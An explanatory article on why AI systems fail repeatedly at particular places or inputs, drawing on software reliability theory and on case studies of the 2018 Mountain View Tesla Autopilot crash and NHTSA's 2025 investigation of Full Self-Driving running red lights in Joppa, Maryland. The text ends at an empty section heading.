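# AI failures that recur at the same place or input, and how to find them before users do

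## Why an AI system can fail every time at the same place

On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo reported both collisions in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

Some AI systems handle nearly every input correctly but fail repeatedly at one highway split, on one kind of page layout or on one string of text. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Reactor and aircraft engineers studied recurring failures long before neural networks were widely used, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI systems too.

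### Random and systematic failure

Engineers call it random failure when a bearing wears out or a solder joint cracks. Such parts fail at different times because no two have quite the same material or history, and replacing the failed part restores the machine. Systematic failure comes from a design mistake that is in every copy of the product from the first day but does harm only when a particular condition occurs. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that programs neither corrode nor suffer fatigue. Software therefore fails only systematically. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. A copy started on 1 March 2016 would have run without fault for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020, and it would have failed the next day along with every other copy.

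*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, states that, as a general rule, a program that has failed once on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. In a neural network, the fault lies in the numbers that training produced rather than in a line of code that somebody wrote. Those numbers are the same in every copy and stay the same until someone changes the network.

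Systematic failures still look random from the outside. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to nobody knowing which of the possible inputs trigger failures, or which inputs will arrive next. Failures counted per month therefore look random to a fleet operator even if every failure has a fixed, repeatable cause, so their apparent randomness is poor evidence that the causes are scattered.

Daniels and Tudor do not dispute that software failures are repeatable, but they object to giving software a failure rate as if it were a bearing. The usual statistical models assume the same chance of success on every run, while real programs carry over information from earlier runs and work in changing surroundings. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such statistics, but DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not. The objection is partly justified for failures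 tied to a place, because a rate measured on one mix of roads or documents can be badly wrong for another.

### Adding up the risk

Every input a system could receive, whether a camera image, a scanned page or a typed question, can be thought of as a point in a very large space. The *failure region* is the set of points on which the system fails. A *trigger* is the condition in the input or the surroundings that causes the failure, such as a worn lane line or a rotated table. *Exposure* is how often a system, or a given person using it, encounters a particular place or input. Software engineers call the full list of these frequencies the operational profile. The *conditional failure probability* is the chance that the system fails, given that it has encountered a particular trigger or place.

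Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, put these quantities together for neural networks that sort inputs into classes. They cut the input space into *m* small cells and wrote the overall probability of an error, λ, as a sum:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell *i* (the exposure), and λᵢ is the chance that the network misclassifies an input from that cell (the conditional failure probability).

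Suppose a lane-keeping system fails once in a million passages at ordinary places and nine times in ten at one highway split, and only one in a million of the fleet's passages goes through that split. The split adds 0.9 failures per million passages to a background of 1, so the fleet's rate is about 1.9 per million, and few people would notice the difference. But a commuter might go through the split once in every 200 passages. For that driver, the same car with the same software fails about 4,500 times per million passages, more than two thousand times the fleet's average, solely because the driver encounters the split more often.

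Engineers have long seen this spread in ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. That rate is an average across users, so someone with unusual habits could have met one of these faults far more often.

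The sum is hard to calculate for a real system. Zhao and colleagues needed 62,500 cells for a toy problem with two input variables, and a photograph has a separate input variable for every pixel. They also note that developers usually collect training data in balanced amounts, so the data do not reflect how often each kind of input turns up in use. For most AI systems, the sum is more a guide to thinking about risk than something anyone can calculate.

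### Bishop's "blobs"

The evidence mostly suggests that inputs that cause failure lie close together, so there are dangerous regions to look for rather than only isolated bad points. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) examined two programs from an experiment on software diversity, both designed to shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings required it. For each known fault, Bishop started from an input that had produced a failure, varied two input values at a time while holding the others fixed, and plotted which neighbouring inputs also failed. He drew 15 of these two-dimensional slices around each starting point. All 30 faults occupied connected regions, which he named "blobs", although many were angular and elongated.

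One of the faults caused a failure only about once in 10,000 runs when Bishop fed the program random inputs, but in several of the slices it caused failures everywhere. The fault depended on just one or two of the input variables, so once those had the wrong values, the program failed whatever the others were. The same can happen on the road. If a worn lane line is enough to cause a car's driving system to make an error, the colour of the vehicle ahead may not matter.

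Bishop also gave a general reason to expect connected failure regions. A program works in steps, and the typical mistake in a step (a boundary in the wrong place, a wrong value in a table, too little precision) corrupts a range of neighbouring values. Later steps may happen to correct some of these values, which removes parts of the region. Earlier steps can bend the region or split it into separate patches, all caused by the same fault.

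He conceded that his programs were simple. Many of the faults were also large ones that developers had already caught, so they were not typical of the faults that remain in software after release. Other researchers have independently found the same pattern. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) cites several of their studies, as well as a classification of the shapes into blocks, strips and isolated points, with blocks and strips being more common. Testing is still difficult because a region can have a sharp edge. Littlewood and Strigini warned in their 1993 article that testers cannot assume software that works on one input will work on a similar one.

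Neural networks also have regions of input where they tend to fail. *DeepHyperion* (2021) describes a search tool that sorts test inputs by recognisable features and maps where a network fails. Thin, left-leaning handwritten digits were very likely to cause an error. For a simulated self-driving car, the dangerous region contained roads with at least one very sharp turn that brought the car close to the edge of its lane. A cell on the map counted as dangerous if its estimated probability of failure was above 0.8 and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 0.65. Sorting the same kind of roads by number of turns and tightest radius revealed no dangerous region, so a tester who sorts by the wrong features may miss a region that exists.

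### Long silence, then failure after failure

Test engineers often draw their inputs at random, but real inputs usually change only a little from one moment to the next, like the temperature in a reactor or the view through a windscreen. Bishop found that this gradual change drastically alters the timing of failures, even when the overall share of failing runs barely differs.

In one simulation, Bishop placed a fault that filled 10% of the input space. With independent random inputs, a program would succeed nine times on average before failing. Bishop instead started the input at the edge of the faulty region and let it drift by at most 3% of its range per run. After the first success, the expected number of further runs without failure was more than 100. After 100 successful runs it rose to more than 1,000, and in the long term it levelled off above 5,000.

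When a program's input changes in small steps, it can enter a region of inputs that cause failure only by crossing the region's boundary, so a working program can fail on the next step only if its input is already within one step of that boundary. How long the program runs before failing depends on the region's surface and the size of the steps, and much less on the region's volume. Once inside, the input needs many small steps to get out, and the program fails on every one. Failures therefore come in bursts separated by long quiet periods, and restarting the software does little to help while the conditions stay the same. The quiet periods are shorter when the input changes faster. Bishop gave the example of an aircraft whose software may run well in level flight but fail when the pilot has to abort a landing.

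Bishop's model doesn't account for people driving the same routes every day. A fleet can cover a great distance before any of its cars reaches a particular fork in the road that the system handles badly, but an owner who lives beside that fork drives through it every morning. Bishop also concluded that testers should find a failure region sooner if they move through the inputs in larger steps than real use would, as long as the steps aren't so large that they skip the region.

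### What "deterministic" can mean

People often call a failure that keeps recurring deterministic. Strictly, this means that the same input always produces the same output. A trained network comes close to this ideal because it is a long calculation with fixed coefficients. But the rule holds only if "input" covers everything that affects the result, as Littlewood and Strigini insisted in their guide, and such an input rarely repeats exactly outside a laboratory. Two cameras that pass the same junction an hour apart record different light and sensor noise. The time of day alone may change how a driverless car handles a familiar road, and IEEE Spectrum's *What self-driving cars tell us about AI risks* names the angle of the sun as a possible cause.

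*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two further reasons why a language model's output varies. The first is sampling, where the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and the software picks one partly by chance. Operators can make the picks repeatable by fixing the starting value of the random number generator, or remove chance by always taking the most likely token. The second reason lies in the server and persists even when operators take either of these steps.

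Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test of this second effect. The researchers asked a model for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, sending the same request 1,000 times with the model set to always choose the most likely token. They got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

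The variation came from other people's traffic. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the chip may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Computers round as they add, so a new order can give a slightly different total. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these differences spread through the layers of the model until one of them changes which token is chosen. When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

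At that first fork, more than 99% of the runs still agreed, so a mistake in the majority answer would have recurred in nearly every run. In practice, a failure is deterministic if its probability at a given place or input is far above the system's average, even if that probability is less than 1. If the system fails four times in five at some place, an inspector who checks a complaint by driving through once has a one-in-five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

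### Why copies fail together

Human drivers learn separately and have different eyes, habits and experience, so one driver often gets right what another got wrong. If two drivers each misjudge one odd scene in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge the same scene only once in 10,000. Two copies of one network have the same weights, so if one misjudges a scene, the other very probably will too. If each copy also misjudges one odd scene in a hundred, the chance that both fail on the same scene stays close to one in a hundred.

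Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without contact with one another. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, mostly where the specification called for awkward geometry. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Across a million test inputs, there were 429 cases in which two or more of the 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Taking a vote among three different programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, while a vote among three copies of one program would not have reduced it at all.

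Different AI models can make nearly the same errors as copies of one model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting is only an analogy for driving, and human drivers may well err together more than forecasters do, since a badly marked junction misleads many of them. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

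When every car in a fleet runs the same model, adding cars means more encounters with the conditions in which that model fails, without adding a car that might handle them differently. But the shared model also makes failures easier to fix than bad habits among human drivers, which have to be corrected one driver at a time. Once engineers understand a failure in one car, they understand it in all of them, and a single software update can remove it from the whole fleet.

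## A worn lane line in Mountain View, 2018

On the morning of March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was travelling to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, was steering the car and controlling its speed. The car left its lane where an exit to State Route 85 splits off to the left, and entered the gore, the paved wedge between a highway lane and an exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and Huang died in hospital. His family said the car had steered toward the same barrier many times before.

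### The last ten seconds

The highway has six southbound lanes there. The far-left lane is a carpool lane that exits to State Route 85, and Huang was in the carpool lane beside it, which continues along US-101. He was using two Autopilot functions: Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a chosen speed but slows behind other vehicles, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is still responsible for watching the road when using them. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes and detected no force from his hands on the wheel for 34.4% of that time, according to Wagman (2020), in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* It had given two visual warnings and one audible warning.

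The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out the final seconds before the crash from a log the car had stored on a memory card. *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020) gives the timings.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | The car follows another vehicle at a distance of about 83 feet, with its cruise control set to 75 mph. |
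| 5.9 seconds | About 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer starts to steer left, toward the gore. It detects no hands on the wheel from here until the impact. |
| About 5 seconds | Autosteer loses the lane lines and begins to follow lines to the left. |
| 3.9 seconds | At 375 feet, the cruise control no longer detects a vehicle ahead, and the car accelerates from 61.9 mph. |
| About 3.5 seconds | Autosteer finds a right-hand line with high confidence. The car is near the middle of the gore and is tracking the 8-inch lines on both sides of it. |
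| 0 | The car hits the barrier's crash cushion at 70.8 mph. |

The car began steering left about a second before Autosteer lost the lines. If the timings are accurate, losing the lines cannot have started the movement, and the car was still tracking two lines as the edges of its lane when it turned.

Huang did not brake or steer away. The car's forward collision warning gave no alert, and its automatic emergency braking did not activate. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020), the NTSB said Tesla had not designed these systems to detect a crash cushion.

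A working cushion of this type collapses like a telescope and slows a car gradually, but a Toyota Prius had already collapsed this one 11 days earlier. The Prius hit it at more than 75 mph, faster than the Tesla. The Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the inner layer of the aorta, according to NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019).

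### The official causes

According to the statement of probable cause in NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of "system limitations". Huang did not respond because he was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board found that Tesla contributed to the crash by monitoring driver engagement ineffectively, which made it easier for Huang to become complacent and inattentive. It also found that the damaged cushion made his injuries worse, and it blamed this on the California Highway Patrol, which had not reported the damage, and the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans), whose maintenance division had systemic problems with repairing safety hardware on time.

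This statement does not mention worn paint. At the public meeting on the case, NTSB staff said they could not pinpoint why the car had steered left, but they thought the likely reason was a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine that affected the cameras, and the vehicle ahead.

The evidence of distraction is also incomplete. The game was open on Huang's phone during the trip, but investigators could not determine how engaged he was with it at the time of the crash, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Autopilot feature questioned in deadly South Bay crash, NTSB report says*.

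### Evidence that the car had done it before

The car's log provides the best evidence that the failure was repeatable. Investigators reviewed 15 days of earlier records, focusing on Huang's trips to work. On February 27, at about 9:31 a.m., Autosteer turned the steering wheel 6 degrees toward the gore, and two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. Huang had his hands on the wheel that time. The Nation Thailand reports that the car moved left toward the same area again days before the crash, and that Huang corrected it in time. BGR's *Alarming details emerge surrounding fiery 2018 Model X crash* (2020) dates that incident to four days before the crash.

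The car made these records before anyone had a reason to dispute them, and the February event happened within a few minutes of the same time of day as the crash. But we can't tell from the steering angles why the car turned. Two events also aren't enough to calculate how likely the car was to fail when it reached the split, because that depends on how often it passed without trouble.

Huang's complaints suggest that it happened more than twice. He had told his wife and brother about the problem, and the family's attorney wrote to the NTSB that the car would veer toward the barrier "in the mornings when he went to work", according to KQED. He had also talked with a friend who owned a Model X about how a software patch had made the car veer. These accounts are second-hand, and they reached investigators after his death through the attorney for his family, which sued Tesla. But the log supports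 them, and Tesla said in a 2018 statement that Huang had told his family Autopilot was unreliable in that exact location. The claim was useful to both sides, because the family wanted to show that the car was at fault and Tesla wanted to show that Huang had known the risk.

The visit to a Tesla service centre two weeks before the crash is much weaker evidence. According to Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020), Huang reported a fault in the GPS and navigation system that stopped the cruise control from working. The service adviser could not reproduce it and did not recall whether Huang had mentioned the gore. The visit does not confirm that he complained about the steering, but it does not count against his story either, because a mechanic in Sunnyvale has little chance of finding a fault that appears only at one split in Mountain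 View.

Shantanu Joshi, another Tesla owner, drove the same stretch to work every day. After hearing of the crash, he filmed his own car there with Autopilot on. The Truth About Cars' *Hold the Line* describes the car following the leftmost line into the gore and giving a warning a split second before Joshi takes the wheel. One video from a driver who was looking for the fault cannot show how often the failure happened, and owners whose cars drove past normally had less reason to post anything. But the same failure in a second car makes a defect in Huang's particular car an unlikely explanation.

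The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found signs of the same problem at other highway splits. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (IIHS, 2018) reports that test drives of a Tesla Model S suggested lane markings and road seams could confuse Autopilot where a highway divides. It also cites a video from the Chicago area, in which a driver filming himself suddenly drops his phone when his car is about to hit a median barrier at a split, and a September 2017 crash in Hayward, California, in which a Model S on Autopilot struck a lane divider. IIHS engineers had seen similar problems in other makers' systems. The trigger therefore seems to be a kind of road layout, of which the Mountain View split was one bad example.

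Tesla cited a figure that seemed to suggest the opposite. It said its customers had driven this stretch on Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015, according to Brown in *Tesla Details Autopilot Safety Record After Fatal Model X Crash*. Electrek quotes Tesla's claim of "over 200 trips per day on this exact stretch of road", all of them successful.

A trip counts as successful even if the driver had to pull the car back. Suppose the car swerved toward the gore on one pass in 100, and drivers caught 999 of every 1,000 swerves. In 85,000 passes there would have been about 850 swerves and, on average, less than one crash. Those passes also span more than two years of software versions and paint wear. If a recent patch had made the steering worse, as Huang told his friend, most of them would be weak evidence of how his car steered in March 2018.

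### How a lane keeper can follow the wrong line

Tesla does not publish its software, but camera-based lane keepers generally work alike. A camera behind the windscreen photographs the road many times a second, and software searches each image for markings. *Machine Vision and Contrast*, from 3M, which sells road markings, describes simpler methods that look for sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and a more complex one that uses a trained neural network. The software then fits a curve to each marking and estimates how reliable the detection is. It picks one curve as the lane's left edge and another as its right, plots a path midway between them, and steers along it.

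On most roads, only one line could be the lane's left edge. At a split, the line on the driver's left divides into two branches. One continues along the lane and the other follows the exit ramp, and the space between them is called the gore. In Mountain View, the branch that marked the edge of Huang's lane was worn. *Hold the Line* describes its paint as barely there in many parts, especially where the split began, while the paint on the exit side was uniform.

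A worn line differs little in brightness from the road, so the software may miss it and take the brighter branch as the left edge of the lane. The lane then appears to widen, and its middle moves left by half the extra width. The car aims 2 feet too far left where the branches are 4 feet apart, and 4 feet too far left where they are 8 feet apart. If this continues, the car crosses the worn branch. The two branches then look like the edges of an ordinary lane, and the lane keeper centres the car between them.

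This explanation fits the log well. It accounts for the steering that began while Autosteer still detected two lane lines, the loss of those lines as the car crossed between lanes, and the new right-hand line detected 3.5 seconds before impact. It also accounts for the acceleration, because once the car had left its lane, the vehicle in front was no longer in its path and the cruise control sped the car up toward 75 mph. But the explanation is a reconstruction, and glare or the vehicle ahead may have done as much as wear to hide the line.

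A system that warns the driver only when its confidence is low would have had little time to help, because Autosteer had no lane lines for only about a second and a half before it had high confidence in the wrong ones. Tesla later changed the software to recognise poor and faded markings better. It also made the hands-off alerts come sooner when the car detects an unusual lane line, or detects neither a valid line nor a vehicle ahead. Another update added a warning and hard braking when the car approaches the end of the space it can drive in, regardless of the lane lines.

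### How much the paint matters

Engineers measure a marking's contrast, which is its brightness compared with the surrounding road, and its retroreflectivity, which is how much of a headlight's beam it sends back toward the vehicle. Retroreflectivity matters mainly at night and is measured in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd for short).

*Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* summarises a trial in which Lundkvist and Fors tested the lane departure warning of a Volvo S80 on Swedish roads. On primary roads the system detected about 99% of markings by day, wet or dry, and on dry nights, but 92% on wet nights. On secondary roads the daytime rate was only 80%, which the researchers attributed to worn or dirty markings. When the sun was low, detection fell to as little as 50%. Low sun therefore reduced detection more than worn or dirty markings did in this trial, which supports the NTSB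 staff's suspicion that paint was only part of the problem in Mountain View.

*Optimizing Lane Departure Warning System towards AI-Centered Autonomous Vehicles* reports tests that varied retroreflectivity and artificial rain separately. Dim paint or rain alone did little harm to a lane departure system's performance, but together they made it miss most of the lines. By day, the system recognised white lines every time, even in heavy rain. At night without rain, it recognised 90% of lines with a retroreflectivity of 142 or 104 mcd. With 20 mm of rain per hour, the rate fell to 70% for the brighter line and 50% for the dimmer one. Above 40 mm per hour, it fell below 30% for the dimmer one.

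Contrast is more relevant to a crash in morning sunshine. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, found in *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* that contrast was critical for lane detection by camera, and that the width and continuity of lines also affected performance. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024) likewise connect low contrast with driver-assistance failures in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*.

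*OpenLKA* (2025) is a dataset of lane-keeping recordings from production cars in ordinary traffic. It includes a worn edge line that a car failed to detect, and a car that drifted more than a metre to the right in heavy rain before its system switched off. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 39,800 seconds of difficult driving from this dataset, covering 13 Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda models, to examine whether the dashboard showed drivers when the car could not detect the lane.

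Nobody can say for every second of a drive whether a camera ought to have been able to detect the lines. Yang and colleagues therefore compared three imperfect signals: the car's lane display, the confidence of a separate camera system on the windscreen, and hard steering by the driver. They used a latent-class model, a method from medicine for judging several diagnostic tests when none is known to be right. Let π be the share of seconds in which the markings are hard to detect, *s* the chance that a signal indicates trouble in such a second, and *f* the chance that it does so in any other second. If the signals err independently, then:

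Share of seconds in which all three indicate trouble = π *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − π) *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

Three yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, each with a similar equation. The shares of the eight combinations must add up to one, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

The model estimated that 13% of the seconds were difficult. The displays reported a lost lane in only 47% of them (79% for Honda, 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai). In half of the periods when the second camera's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never reported a problem. When it did report one, it usually did so at once, so a driver who got no warning at the start was unlikely to get one later. When the display gave no warning and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than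 when both systems detected the lines.

These figures depend on the signals erring independently, which is doubtful for two cameras facing the same glare. If both tend to miss the same lines, the displays probably performed worse than estimated. The study also uses low confidence as the sign of trouble, so it would not detect a car that confidently follows the wrong line, as Huang's did just before the crash.

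Wear alone was a poor predictor of low camera confidence. The second camera had low confidence in 13% of seconds on faded markings and 8% on clear ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after Yang and colleagues adjusted for speed, traffic and other conditions. Most worn lines cause no trouble, but the one in Mountain View was unusual because it lay beside a brighter line that led toward a barrier.

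### What Tesla could have known

Within days of the crash, Tesla could count how often its cars had passed this stretch with Autopilot on, so it had telemetry it could search by location. The useful search would have been for passes on which Autosteer turned left near the split and the driver turned the wheel back. Huang's log contained at least one such pass, and a daily commuter could have produced many. A statistical test for hot spots could then have shown whether drivers intervened there more often than on similar stretches of road.

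It is less clear whether Tesla had the necessary data before the crash. Investigators read the steering angles from a memory card inside the car, and a company can count trips without collecting every steering movement. But Tesla could have programmed its cars to send a short record whenever a driver overrode Autosteer. The Hayward crash, six months earlier, had given it a reason to look at highway splits in particular.

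US regulators had not required makers to keep such records. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* covers a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024 that involved a Ford system. It lists the lack of federal rules on data recording and makers' inadequate awareness of crashes among the issues. If a maker can miss crashes, it can easily miss the far more frequent occasions when a driver corrects the steering in time.

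### What California could have known

Caltrans had plenty of evidence that the split was dangerous, although none of it concerned Autopilot. Its crews had repaired this crash cushion more than twice as often as any other at a left exit in the nine-county San Francisco Bay district. Vehicles had struck it at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, and one of those crashes was fatal. The cushion was out of order then too, more than 45 days after an earlier collision. Another vehicle hit it in May 2018, two months after Huang's death.

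These counts are not adjusted for traffic volume, so they do not prove that the layout was at fault, but they suggest that the place was difficult for people as well as software. David Aylor, who managed the insurance institute's active safety tests, said that such splits can be tricky for human drivers. A road agency that looked for the cause of the strikes might have found the worn line without knowing anything about lane-keeping systems.

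Caltrans's manual allowed one week to repair a damaged cushion. This one was damaged on March 12, but the Highway Patrol did not report it, and Caltrans workers discovered the damage on March 20. They put out cones and barricades while their supervisor looked for a replacement, which a crew installed on March 26, three days after Huang's crash. Caltrans later said it was improving its repair tracking, staff training and maintenance manual.

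### Using vehicles to find worn lines

Road agencies have long used instruments to measure road markings, and cameras now make this cheaper. FDOT, Florida's transportation department, reports that a machine-vision device for large surveys measured retroreflectivity with more than 96% accuracy in the laboratory. On the road, its measurements agreed well with those from handheld instruments over trips of up to 6 miles. Ambient light and pavement conditions limited its measurements of contrast, the property that matters most by day.

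Ordinary phones can also help find worn lane lines. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) provides an open dataset and software for grading lines from geotagged smartphone video. The software scores the markings' contrast, continuity, and whether they make sense as lane lines, without people having to label every image. *Comparative Analysis of Advanced AI-based Object Detection Models* (2025) compares other AI tools for the same job in daylight, and cites work that uses data from lane-keeping sensors to decide which markings to repaint first.

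That last idea could cover nearly every busy road. Yang and colleagues cite figures showing that 86.3% of US vehicles of model year 2023 had lane keeping assist, up from 1.4% for model year 2015. Carmakers could give road agencies a constantly updated map of bad markings by sharing where their cameras lose the lines, but the map could be misleading. In the study, the model of car explained most of the variation in how often the display showed a lost lane, and Toyotas showed one less often on faded lines (21% of seconds) than on clear ones (31%). An agency would need to compare reports from the same model on different roads instead of adding up all the reports. Even then, it would miss splits where cars follow the wrong line without showing a lost lane, unless the data also included drivers' corrections.

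Current US rules are based more on what human drivers can see than on what cameras can detect. A 2022 federal rule requires road agencies to have a method for keeping lane lines at a retroreflectivity of 50 mcd or above in dry conditions on most roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Federal research on such minimums, including *Updates to Research on Recommended Minimum Levels for Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity* (Debaillon, Carlson and colleagues, 2007), focused on what drivers need at night. A line could meet the rule with less than half the retroreflectivity of the 104 mcd line that the lane departure system mostly missed in heavy night rain. The rule also doesn't address poor contrast in sunshine.

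The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) says it is still unclear how automated vehicles and human drivers differ in what they need from markings. Better markings may still be worth the money, since Austroads estimated that the safety benefits of improving them would be 3.28 times the cost. An agency with a limited budget could start with highway splits, where a few hundred feet of fresh paint might keep both human drivers and lane-keeping systems out of the gore.

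## Repeated red-light running at one Maryland intersection

On October 7, 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation (PE25012) into Teslas that broke traffic laws. Its evidence included several Teslas running a red light at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced driver-assistance package than the Autopilot in the Mountain View crash. FSD also handles turns and traffic lights, but the driver is still responsible for obeying the law.

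The opening filing, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports involve one or more of three kinds of violation. Tesla filed the crash reports, as a federal order requires.

| Alleged violation | Owners' complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
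| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six red-light crashes, the Tesla drove into the intersection against the light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries.

At least some of the cars stopped completely before running the light. In June 2025, a Florida owner complained to NHTSA that a Model Y had waited at a red light for about 45 seconds, then suddenly accelerated through it. Drivers have little reason to expect this after the car has stopped correctly, so NHTSA is examining whether FSD gives them enough warning and time to react.

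A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it, so the failure happens afterwards. The camera could lose sight of the light, or the software could mistake another lane's green light for the car's. The planning software could also start the car moving even though the light is still red. NHTSA has not said which of these happened.

Before opening the investigation, the agency worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police. It wrote that the problem "may be repeatable" because multiple incidents had occurred at the Joppa intersection. It also wrote that it understood Tesla had since taken action there. It did not name the intersection or say how many incidents had happened or what Tesla had changed.

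### Could it be a coincidence?

Even if every intersection were equally risky, two incidents would sometimes happen at the same one by chance. Let *sᵢ* be the share of all passes with FSD on that go through intersection *i*. The chance that two particular incidents both happen there is *sᵢ*². Among *n* incidents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so:

Expected same-site pairs = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

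The 25 red-light reports make 300 pairs. If drivers used 300,000 intersections equally, the sum in brackets would be 1/300,000, and the expected number of matching pairs would be about 0.001. But some areas have more Teslas than others, and some intersections get far more traffic. If this makes matches as likely as they would be with 3,000 equally used intersections, the expected number rises to 0.1.

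Under these assumptions, the chance of at least one match is therefore between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If it is near 1 in 10, two incidents at one intersection would be only moderately strong evidence of a local cause. Three would be much stronger evidence, because with 3,000 equally used intersections, the expected number of sets of three incidents that match by chance is about 0.0003. NHTSA's word "multiple" could mean two or three.

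The calculation also assumes 25 separate incidents, but an owner's complaint and a Tesla crash report can describe the same collision. Police who know about one crash may also look harder for others at the same place. Either would make matches more common than the formula predicts. Still, a local cause is the most plausible explanation, and NHTSA's wording, "may be", seems about right for this kind of evidence.

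### What a fix at one intersection proves

Tesla could have fixed the problem at Joppa by correcting the map data that tells the car which light applies to which lane, by routing cars around the intersection, or by retraining the neural network on recordings from Joppa and similar places. NHTSA's wording suggests a local fix, but it is also consistent with a general software update that happened to solve the problem at Joppa.

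If a purely local fix worked, it would support the idea that something about the intersection triggered the failure. Changing the map at one intersection keeps cars out of the network's failure region there, but the region remains, and a car may enter it at another intersection where, for example, the lights stand at the same awkward angle.

Owners have reported similar behaviour elsewhere. Carrier Management quotes a Houston driver who told NHTSA in 2024 that FSD was driving through red lights and stopping at green ones, and that Tesla staff had seen the problem on a test drive. OECD's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving System Fails to Stop at Red Lights* (2024) records similar reports from August of that year. Futurism reports that several drivers blamed a new software version, and describes a video of a Tesla trying to run a red light in Newark, New Jersey. In February 2026, months after NHTSA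 reported that Tesla had taken action at Joppa, a Model 3 owner told NHTSA that the car had twice slowed almost to a stop at a red light and then driven through.

Nobody has verified that last complaint, and none of these reports shows that the trigger was the same as at Joppa. The Houston car seems to have confused red and green, which is a different mistake from waiting at a red light and then starting before it turns green. But the reports show that a repair at one intersection could not have resolved FSD's problems with traffic lights elsewhere.

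A better test would start with a list of intersections that share the suspected trigger. Engineers could run the old and new software on recordings from all of them, then check the results on the road. The repair probably works at all intersections with that trigger if the old software fails at most of the listed ones and the new software fails at none, but it doesn't if the new software is better only at Joppa.

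Road checks take a lot of driving. A common rule of thumb is that after *n* passes without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. So 150 clean passes show only that the rate is probably below 2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean passes, or 300 days at an intersection with 100 FSD passes a day.

### The investigation since then

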